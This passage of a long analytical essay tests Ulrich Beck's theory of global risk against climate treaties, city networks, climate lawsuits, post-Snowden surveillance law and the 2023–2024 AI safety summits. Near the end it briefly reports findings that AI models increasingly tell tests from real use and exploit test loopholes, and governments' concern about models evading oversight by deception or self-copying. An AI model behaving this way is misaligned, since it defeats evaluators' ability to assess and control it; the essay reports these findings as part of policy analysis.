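A defender of Beck can point out that nearly every state joined the convention, including states at war with each other. The talks continued after the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the failure at Copenhagen and the first American withdrawal, and each time governments designed something new with wider participation than before. Countries that would not otherwise discuss their energy policy with outsiders now report on it regularly, which fits Beck's idea of enforced communication across borders fairly well.

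The European Union also supports Beck, at least in words. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) says climate neutrality is in the Union's "existential interest, ecologically, economically and geopolitically". This is cosmopolitan realpolitik almost in Beck's own terms. The Union also has a binding goal, and its emissions are 35.6 per cent below their 1990 level. The Commission also reports that new wind and solar power saved more than 5 billion euros' worth of gas in 2025, a benefit that didn't depend on what other countries did.

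Sceptics point to emissions, which are about two thirds higher than in 1990 after more than three decades of talks. UNEP finds that over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Governments have known about the danger since the first IPCC report and have restated it every year, so ignorance cannot explain the increase. On this reading, recognising the danger led to conferences and excellent science, but governments would not bear the costs of acting on it.

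The sceptics have the stronger case on costly changes in conduct, but Beck's defenders have it on almost every earlier step. Nearly all governments have jointly acknowledged the problem, and the IPCC is the most developed shared assessment that governments have built for any hazard. Governments make their promises publicly, and outsiders can check them. Binding rules have been more limited. Kyoto bound a minority of emitters to results, while the Paris Agreement binds nearly everyone to procedures. Governments have so far achieved either broad membership or strict duties, but not both. Europe has made costly changes in conduct, though such changes are patchy elsewhere.

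Danger clearly caused the first steps, when no remedy was cheap and nobody offered to pay, but it explains the later ones less well. The American position changed with the party in the White House, while the evidence of harm only grew stronger. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory of costs and damage better explains the behaviour of oil exporters, which have been draggers throughout, and small islands, which have been pushers, but it cannot explain the American reversals either.

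All the large emitters took part until the United States, the second largest, left. The Global Carbon Project estimates that China, the largest, accounts for about half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles. Many analysts expect China to cut its emissions by more than the 7 to 10 per cent it has promised. Because China sells most of the world's solar panels and batteries and imports most of the oil it uses, its government has good reasons to adopt these technologies at home that have little to do with the treaty. It also has good reasons not to let other countries hold it to a specific emissions target.

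## Beck's later cases: cities, climate disasters and mass surveillance

Beck had predicted that shared danger makes states cooperate, but he changed his argument as climate diplomacy stalled. *Varieties of Second Modernity and the Cosmopolitan Vision* (Beck, 2016), written for a 2010 talk in Japan, cites the poor results at Copenhagen and the hesitant response to the financial crisis as signs that international institutions could not meet the challenges governments had created them to address. He began to look for the effects of danger outside treaties, rather than drop the prediction or ask for more time.

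In a lecture in Moscow in June 2012, Beck contrasted "cooperate or fail" with a darker scenario, which he named after Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. In that scenario, governments respond to danger by making the state of emergency normal. His example was the euro crisis. Fear that the currency would collapse pushed European governments into joint action, but by his account Germany and the other creditors dictated terms to the debtors, and leaders bypassed their parliaments. This was a large concession, because the European Union had been his model. He added that cosmopolitan realpolitik "by no means always works" and that little was known about how the two scenarios mix.

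In *Cosmopolitanized Nations* (2013), Beck and Daniel Levy, a Stony Brook University sociologist who studies how societies remember atrocities, moved the argument from governments to national identity. They argue that nations survive globalization, but that their members increasingly imagine the national future in terms of dangers they share with foreigners. This doesn't require goodwill, because people deal with distant strangers out of their own interest in survival. Beck and Levy also suggest that cosmopolitan realpolitik could become the doctrine of weaker nations, which would use it to bind dominating powers with "golden handcuffs". In Beck's earlier version, states accepted such constraints voluntarily because they gained by them. It is much less obvious how a weak state could impose them on a strong one.

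### What metamorphosis means

In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, Beck (2015) now looks for a process he calls metamorphosis, an unplanned change in the frame within which people judge what is normal, possible and acceptable. It comes about as a side effect of other things, whereas ordinary social change leaves that frame in place. Unlike a revolution, it has no programme or opponents. Beck's clearest example is the Holocaust. Killing Jews had been legal under Nazi law, but after the war it became, in hindsight, a crime against humanity. Beck thought this shift went deeper than a change in the law.

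Beck died on 1 January 2015, before finishing *The Metamorphosis of the World*. His wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, prepared the manuscript with two colleagues, and it appeared in 2016. In a review article of the same title, Mythen finds three forms of metamorphosis in the book: scholars and others come to see the world in new categories, institutions adapt after their failures become plain, and moral standards shift.

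Beck called the hopeful part of this "emancipatory catastrophism". His earlier work dealt with the bad side effects of good things, such as the coolants that made refrigerators safe but thinned the ozone layer. Now he was interested in the good side effects of bad things. Climate change, he argued, had already created an expectation that economies, laws and politics must and can change, "even if it fails at conferences and in politics". This replaces the earlier prediction that states would bind themselves with a prediction that people will come to expect them to, which can be true even if every negotiation collapses.

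### Hurricane Katrina

Beck had earlier cited Hurricane Katrina as a disaster that put American poverty on television. In 2015 he used it to describe a sequence that other disasters might follow.

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005, floodwalls gave way, and water covered most of New Orleans. Beck describes this as an anthropological shock, an event that people feel has permanently marked their memory and changed their future. Scholars and activists then connected environmental danger with the history of American racism, two subjects they had kept apart. Quincy Thomas Stewart and Rashawn Ray, for example, wrote in 2007 of a "race flood" that had shaped American lives since colonial times. Researchers had long known that floods hit some groups harder than others, but according to Beck nobody had treated flooding as a question of environmental justice. He calls making this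 connection a social catharsis. It led to a new norm, under which people in many countries judge a flood by who lived in its path and why.

Beck insists that none of this happens automatically. "Carrier groups", mostly activists and academics, must convince others what the threat is, who the victims are, who is responsible and what outsiders should do. This makes the account more believable than the earlier idea of catharsis, in which a shock seemed to reconcile enemies by itself.

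Beck's evidence for the shift is thin, however, and comes almost entirely from academic writing. To show that the justice frame spread around the world, he quotes a 2009 survey by the geographer Gordon Walker, which lists nine studies on places from South Africa to Taiwan. Three of the nine appeared before 2005, and none after 2006. Scholars abroad were evidently taking up environmental justice before Katrina, as one would expect, since the American movement goes back at least to protests in 1982 against a toxic waste dump in a largely Black county of North Carolina. Katrina probably added flooding to the movement's concerns, which is a smaller change than creating a new global norm.

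Mythen doubts that the disaster tangibly redistributed wealth or security between ethnic groups in the United States. The rebuilding of New Orleans supports his view. Louisiana's main programme for homeowners, Road Home, often based its grants on what a house had been worth before the storm, so a family in a Black neighbourhood could receive less than a white family with the same damage. Campaigners sued in 2008, and the authorities settled in 2011. The campaigners did use the new way of seeing floods, but against a programme that officials had designed after the supposed catharsis. The norm reached federal policy in 2021, when President Biden set a goal that disadvantaged communities should receive 40 per cent of the benefits of certain federal climate and environmental spending. President Trump abolished the goal when he returned to office in January 2025.

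In *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, Beck's co-author Levy (2016) objects that the word "emancipatory" assumes a good outcome and steady development towards it. He prefers "cosmopolitan catastrophism", which allows for people who respond to a catastrophe by turning back to the nation. He is right about the word, but neither he nor Beck says when to expect which response.

### World cities

Beck also thought cities might succeed where states had failed. *How Climate Change Might Save the World* argues that world cities are becoming the main cosmopolitan actors, and that anyone seeking answers to climate change should look to the "United Cities" as well as the United Nations. Beck expected cities to make more collectively binding decisions, as they had before nation-states existed. He thought that mayors could win votes with climate policy, and that cities compete and cooperate across borders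 without quarrelling over sovereignty.

In *Positive Developments Can Result From Climate Change*, a 2014 interview with Social Europe, Beck adds that city dwellers experience climate change directly, since they see floods and smell it in car exhaust. But carbon dioxide has no smell, so people in traffic are smelling other pollutants, which harm them immediately and locally. A mayor who restricts cars can give voters cleaner air before the next election and lower carbon emissions too, though her city gets almost none of the climate benefit of its own cuts. If cities lead, local gains explain it better than a shared global danger does.

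Beck partly accepts this. He borrows the philosopher Blaise Pascal's wager that a person loses nothing by believing in God, even if God does not exist. Beck says governments that accept climate change likewise gain new markets and better cities, whether or not the sceptics are right. But if acting cost nothing, nobody would have a motive to free ride or need a catastrophe to make them act. Governments have spent thirty years arguing over costs that the wager leaves out.

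The largest test of Beck's hopes is C40, a network that began in October 2005 when representatives of 18 large cities met in London. At the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, it helped stage a rival event for more than 100 mayors under the slogan "While Nations Talk, Cities Act". It now has 97 member cities, with some 920 million people in their wider urban areas (C40, 2026). It holds no negotiations, and members that want to move faster do not wait for the rest. Cities must earn their membership each year by meeting performance requirements, which include having a climate plan consistent with 1.5 degrees of warming. C40 reports that emissions have peaked in 73 per cent of the members for which it has data, and that three quarters of its cities are cutting emissions faster than their countries.

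These figures cannot show what the network achieves. A club that admits cities for their climate performance will have members that perform well, even if membership adds nothing. Rich cities have also lost much of their heavy industry, and their residents now buy goods whose emissions are counted elsewhere.

Lot, Goyal and Hoppe (2025), in *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?*, tried to separate the effect of joining the C40 network from the effect of the kind of city that joins. They followed 795 cities in the mostly rich countries of the OECD from 2002 to 2018, 40 of which joined C40 in that period. They compared the change in each of these 40 cities' carbon dioxide emissions after joining with the change over the same period in cities outside the network, allowing for income, population, weather, national government and each city's earlier trend. They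 found no statistically significant relationship between membership and emissions. In a closer study of Bogotá and Copenhagen, they found that C40 helped raise or maintain the cities' ambitions but had little influence on planning and implementation.

With only forty cities, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it ends before most of the plans for 1.5 degrees could have done much. Its emissions data come from an inventory that spreads each country's fuel emissions over a map, using the positions of power stations and the brightness of lights at night, so a city that insulates its houses or electrifies its buses might look no different. Lot and colleagues chose this inventory because cities' own figures also have faults, and they cite research suggesting that C40 members systematically under-report.

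Narrower studies have produced more favourable results for the networks. *Can transnational municipal networks mitigate the carbon pollution of the world's power plants?* (Grant, Leffel and Johnson, 2023) found that power plants emit less carbon dioxide in cities that belong to such networks, especially in poorer countries, after allowing for plant type and national policy. Climate Strategies describes an analysis of 512 cities with more than a million people, in which C40 membership was associated with more large solar projects but membership of five other networks was not. Networks may well help with particular investments, but nobody has shown convincingly that they lower a city's total emissions.

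Cities also lack the binding authority that Beck expected them to gain. New York City could not charge drivers for entering central Manhattan until the state legislature allowed it in 2019. The governor stopped the scheme weeks before its planned start in 2024. It began in January 2025, and the following month the Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval. Mayors can act while national governments are still negotiating, but they mostly rely on powers that higher levels of government grant and can take back.

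### Climate change in court

Beck expected little from existing law. He wrote in 2015 that people harmed by climate change often have nobody in particular to complain to and can merely "howl at the moon". National legal systems exclude foreigners and people not yet born, which benefits those who cause the harm. But he thought new norms might eventually produce new law, and later events have supported him more on this point than on cities.

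In June 2015, six months after Beck's death, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, reasoning that climate change threatens the lives and homes that human rights law protects. The government closed an Amsterdam coal power station four years early and narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a climate law that left most of the cuts until after 2030 would unfairly restrict the freedom of people living then. The German government raised its target for 2030 from a 55 per cent cut to 65 per cent. By the end of 2024, people and organisations around the world had brought nearly 3,000 climate cases, about two thirds in the United States.

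The German ruling also had a limit. Some of the complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The judges left open whether Germany owed them any protection, and found that it had not violated their rights in any case. Beck had hoped that law would take account of both the future and people abroad, but the ruling mostly did so only for the future.

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE. He asked it to pay about half a per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake, in line with RWE's share of historical emissions. A court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the risk to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter can in principle owe people on another continent a share of such costs in proportion to its emissions.

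Two months later the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, addressed the duties of states. Law students in the South Pacific had proposed the case in 2019, Vanuatu's government took it up, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly requested the court's opinion without a vote. Large emitters, including the United States and China, argued that the climate treaties already set out what states owe. The court unanimously disagreed, finding that states also have duties under human rights law and under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind even states outside the treaties. A country's pledges must reflect its highest possible ambition. A government that fails to act against emissions, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and may owe reparation if someone can prove a sufficiently direct link to the damage.

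Vanuatu's campaign is the best example so far of the weak nations Beck and Levy imagined seeking golden handcuffs. A state with about 300,000 people and almost no emissions obtained a legal standard that applies to the United States even outside the Paris Agreement. But the opinion is advisory, and no one can enforce it. Four months later, governments at the Belém conference failed to agree on a roadmap away from fossil fuels, and the Antalya conference a year after that ended without a pact.

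Even binding judgments depend on the losing government to carry them out. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had failed to protect a group of older women from the effects of climate change, and both chambers of the Swiss parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough. In the United States, 21 young people who sued the federal government over climate change in 2015 spent ten years in procedural disputes, until the Supreme Court declined to revive their case in March 2025.

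### Digital freedom risk

Beck's one extended case from digital technology began in June 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. The documents described Prism, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails and other data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They also described the mass interception of internet traffic by the NSA's British partner.

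In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, Beck added the affair to his list of global risks. He used the term "digital freedom risk" for the danger that states and companies together gain so much control over information that people lose their freedom without knowing it. He considered it the most fragile global risk, meaning the one the public could most easily lose sight of.

Beck compared surveillance with nuclear power. Chernobyl and Fukushima started public arguments because something had visibly gone wrong. With surveillance, he argued, the catastrophe would be control so complete that nobody noticed it, and each improvement in the system makes discovery less likely. People feel the effects of a flood or an illness, but "freedom dies without human beings being physically hurt". In an interview published by the LSE, he said that people could be under global surveillance and not recognise it until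 it was too late. The public knew of the danger only because one man had used the system's own information against it.

That raised the question of who would keep the danger in view once the headlines faded. Democratic states were poor candidates because they did the spying and could not be trusted to stop it. Users depended on the services that exposed them. Beck thought Europe's courts and data protection officers failed even when they worked properly, because data crossed the borders where their powers ended. Telling people to encrypt their messages only treated a global problem as a private one. He called for a worldwide human right to data protection, and suggested requiring digital companies to recognise that employees who discover abuses have a professional duty to resist.

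Beck's account of why people overlook surveillance is persuasive, but the case fits his wider theory badly. He describes all global risks except terrorism as by-products of successful modernization, but intelligence agencies collected surveillance data on purpose. They also benefited from it, so under cosmopolitan realpolitik the states that produced this hazard had no reason to stop. Any pressure would have to come from the people and governments they spied on.

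### What followed the Snowden disclosures

Brazil and Germany took the matter to the UN after reports that the NSA had monitored President Dilma Rousseff's communications and Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In December 2013 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on privacy in the digital age. In it, the Assembly affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline and asked states to review their surveillance. The United States and its allies joined the consensus after softening a passage that had linked surveillance abroad to human rights violations. The Human Rights Council created a special rapporteur on privacy in 2015, and further resolutions followed, but none of these measures created the enforceable right that Beck wanted.

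European law changed more. The European Commission had proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, seventeen months before Snowden's disclosures, so they cannot have prompted it. But companies were lobbying hard against the draft, and the scandal strengthened its supporters. The European Parliament backed it by 621 votes to 10 in March 2014, and it has applied since May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Although Snowden had exposed spying by governments, the main European law that his disclosures helped to pass restrains companies and ordinary public bodies and does not cover national security.

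The courts dealt more directly with the surveillance itself. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could read it. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which more than 4,000 American companies received European data. In July 2020 it struck down the successor, Privacy Shield, finding that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy. In 2022 President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to keep their collection "necessary" and "proportionate", and set up a body to hear foreigners' complaints. The European Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

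Beck was too pessimistic in thinking such institutions helpless beyond their own territory. European judges got the United States to change its intelligence rules by threatening a flow of data that American companies needed. This pressure resembles the trade rules of the ozone treaty more than enforced communication, and the American concession rests on an executive order that any president can withdraw. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's guarantee of private telecommunications, which Beck had dismissed as a phrase from a vanished world, protects foreigners abroad from German intelligence.

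Mass surveillance continued. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but in 2018 and again in 2024 it renewed the law behind Prism, which targets foreigners. Britain wrote its agencies' bulk powers into an act of Parliament in 2016. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's earlier safeguards were inadequate, but accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. Governments thus set legal rules for much of what they had been doing in secret. This made them more accountable, but it was hardly the global norm that Beck hoped a public shock would produce.

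### When a norm counts

The revised thesis is easier to satisfy than the old one, and in its loosest form too easy, because someone will call for justice after almost any disaster. Levy even argues that widely reported failures to protect human rights are what make those rights politically consequential. This is partly right, since nobody can be accused of breaking a standard that does not exist, but it allows failures to protect rights to count as evidence for the theory as readily as successes. Beck goes further when he grants that metamorphosis may be too slow to prevent climate catastrophe, and then calls such a catastrophe "the worst mode of metamorphosis". Since the term then covers both averting a catastrophe and suffering one, it cannot be used to predict which will happen.

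A stricter version of Beck's claim is worth keeping, in which a new norm counts only if it makes someone with power do what they would otherwise have refused to do. The Dutch coal plant, Germany's 2030 target and the 2022 US order all meet this test. Hurricane Katrina meets it only in part, because the policy it may have inspired did not survive a change of president. C40 has raised ambitions, but its effect on total emissions remains unproven.

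In the cases that pass, the plaintiffs argued from danger, but their arguments had force because of older institutions, a factor missing from Beck's theory. The Dutch and German governments gave way to courts they were already in the habit of obeying, and Washington gave way to a court that controlled access to a market. Beck came close to this point in Moscow, when he said that whether a problem has a cosmopolitan solution depends on the framework in which people decide it. The largest producers of a hazard are often outside any such framework. No court can make China burn less coal, or the United States stop reading foreigners' email, unless their governments choose to obey, so the revised thesis, like the treaties, leaves the problem of binding them unsolved.

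## The AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul

Few events since Beck's death look more like his cosmopolitan moment than the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, signed the same warning about AI there, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They signed even though no disaster had prompted the meeting, nobody was paying them, and the two rivals were restricting each other's access to advanced chips and the metals used to make them.

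### What the Bletchley Declaration asks of governments

The British government had invited ministers, companies and researchers to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that people may misuse these models on purpose, or that developers may lose control of models whose aims do not match human intentions. The signatories worry especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

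This comes close to Beck's definition of a global risk. The signatories call many AI risks "inherently international in nature", which fits what Beck calls delocalization. They also say that the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which fits what he calls incalculability. They do not discuss whether the harm could be compensated afterwards.

Under the Bletchley Declaration, universities and civil society have a part to play in AI safety, but companies that develop unusually powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. The governments that signed it agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which may differ from country to country. They also agreed to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024.

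None of this creates a legal duty. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", and where they mention regulation, they ask for it to be proportionate and good for innovation. Almost the only commitment with a date was to hold the next meeting. A government could have signed and then done nothing, and nobody could have shown that it had broken its word.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments and the European Union, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies should help test new models before release. Developers were expected to do more under this agreement than under the declaration. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four major developers involved had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed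 to. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

### A catastrophe that had not happened

Governments wrote the nuclear treaties after Chernobyl, but the Bletchley summit addressed a catastrophe that had not yet happened, so it depended on what Beck called staging. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a London speech that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

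Beck expected scientists, journalists and politicians to do the staging, and powerful producers of the hazard to resist it. DuPont disputed the case against CFCs for years, and oil exporters still argue over the wording of climate reports. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the sentence about extinction. This can be read as testimony against their own interest, which would make it more credible. The same executives may also have seen an advantage in signing, since a company gains something by describing its product as powerful enough to end the world, and large firms can afford regulation better than small ones.

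The closest precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which governments also adopted in response to a danger they only anticipated. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it was a treaty with a procedure for adding binding protocols. Bletchley supports Beck's view that anticipating a danger can be enough to bring rivals into talks, but in both cases anticipation alone produced only the least demanding forms of cooperation.

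### Two lists of countries at Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts, which the Australian government reprints in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union, the same group that agreed on testing at Bletchley, signed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement the next day.

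The leaders named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The ministers described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

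The promise to agree on shared risk thresholds was potentially the most useful made at either summit, because an agreed threshold can discourage free riding even when nobody knows where the danger begins. The Paris AI Action Summit ended without shared thresholds, and companies continued to set their own.

China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul but signed neither the leaders' text nor the ministers'. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future and signed the statement in Paris. The leaders' pledge to promote "democratic values" might explain why China did not sign their text, but China also did not sign the ministers' statement, which left that phrase out.

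### Sixteen companies and their thresholds

The summit's best-known product was a set of eight promises by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining promises cover investment in safety, internal responsibility, openness to the public and the role of outsiders. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the summit in France.

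On paper this is stricter than anything the governments accepted. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, welcomed the promises in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

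Four more companies joined later, which made twenty. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, counted what they had published in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

| Among the 20 signatories, by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Set out capability thresholds | 9 |
| Gave conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Gave conditions for halting development | 8 |

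The deadline clearly had some effect. In August 2024, METR studied three such policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all adopted before the Seoul summit. By METR's March 2025 analysis, just after the deadline, there were nine more. The total was still twelve in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, had published a framework. METR mentions that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents. Even if those count, six companies broke the simplest promise, which was to publish a framework.

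The published frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Most companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, but do not make clear who could order a pause. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Plans for preventing a loss of control often only described research still to be done.

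These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and a young industry will naturally compare poorly with aviation. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent, so the technology's novelty does not explain the whole shortfall.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several measure the risk of their own models against what competitors have already released. Measuring risk this way makes free riding easy, because if one company lowers its standard, the others can lower theirs without breaking a promise.

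Legislation has since given some of the promises legal force. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine a developer up to a million dollars for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can show that they comply with European AI law by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework.

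In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Seoul the companies had promised to have outsiders test their models and to consider independent evaluations "as appropriate", but they had not promised to let evaluators work inside the company. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners welcomed the change but asked for evaluators that AI companies do not own, that keep full editorial control, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. The title of a Brookings commentary that month, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), states the remaining difficulty.

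### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report, with Bengio as its chair. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About thirty researchers write it, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes for review to companies, civil society groups and a panel of advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. The British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Bengio's institute in Montreal run the secretariat.

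The IPCC is the obvious model, but governments have much less say over the AI report. Their advisers give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. This makes the report faster to produce, with a new edition every year and shorter updates in between. It also means that no government can delete a sentence it dislikes. But no government has approved the text either, so a minister can disown its findings more easily than those of an IPCC summary.

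The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Where experts differ, it gives their positions and lists the missing evidence. Economists disagree, for instance, on whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces. The second edition uses four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed, a point Beck had already made about the Iraq War.

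The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The evidence is strongest for harms that are already happening. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the weaknesses in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

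The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that the systems it examined lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. This makes AI harder to assess than CFCs or carbon dioxide, because a gas does not behave differently when someone measures it. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and descriptions of what models can do go out of date within months.

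The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier versions and then declined to support the final one. China remained on the panel. The country with the leading AI companies left the shared assessment just as the evidence was improving. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

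### How the network of safety institutes lost the word "safety"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, where the United States announced its own, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported. At Seoul, the leaders said they wanted to connect such institutes. An international network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members said in their founding statement, the Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), that they aimed to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced systems and suggest solutions to minimise harm.

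A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the dropped word in its headline. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the British minister for AI talked mainly about trust, which he presented as the foundation of progress.

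Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration had turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network probably changed its own name to keep the United States in, although no member has said so. If that is right, it was a fairly good decision, because the United States was still a member in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators.

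UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that guidance, which covers how to choose tests, how to elicit a model's full capabilities, and how to make results from different laboratories comparable. This work is useful because nobody could enforce a threshold without agreed ways of measuring. But it does not cover what test result should stop a company from releasing a model, which the ministers at Seoul had meant to answer. The change of name signals that the network has, at least officially, given up a shared judgement about danger in favour of a shared method for measuring capability. In Beck's terms, governments are agreeing on what counts as proof while leaving open what it would oblige anyone to do.

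### Prestige, companies and present harms

Before the Bletchley summit began, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that the government had invited AI companies but shut out the people already affected by the technology at work, in policing or in credit decisions. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a related point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts off his health care.

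The declaration only partly supports this objection. The signatories mention bias, privacy, employment and housing, and call such issues "critically important", but the agenda they set concerns frontier risk. The scientific report later shifted in the same direction. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel, which is a reasonable division of labour as long as governments listen to both.

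Britain's interest in prestige was evident at both summits. On the last day in Seoul, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, praised the "Bletchley Effect" of a summit she said she had spearheaded. Sunak had ended the Bletchley summit with a friendly public interview of Elon Musk. Companies that signed in Seoul received praise from two governments at once, nine months before anyone could check the result. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found after the deadline that the companies had fallen short of their promises, and warned that they should not benefit from the reputation such promises bring.

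Defenders can reply that the summits produced results even if vanity and commercial interest drove them. Before November 2023, governments had no common text on catastrophic AI risk, hardly any staff able to test a frontier model, and no agreed right to see one before its release. Within about a year they had some of each. The critics' preferred summit might have been fairer, but it is not obvious that China or the AI companies would have attended, or that it would have led to institutes able to examine the models. The defence is weaker on access to models, which still depended on the companies' consent.

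### Which producers stayed

Measured against the five marks of cooperation, Bletchley fully achieved joint acknowledgement and began a shared scientific assessment. The checkable promises came from companies rather than states, and neither summit produced binding rules. Changes in conduct that required sacrifice are hard to find. Governments funded institutes, and some developers delayed or restricted models, but Anthropic and OpenAI had written the policies behind such decisions before Seoul.

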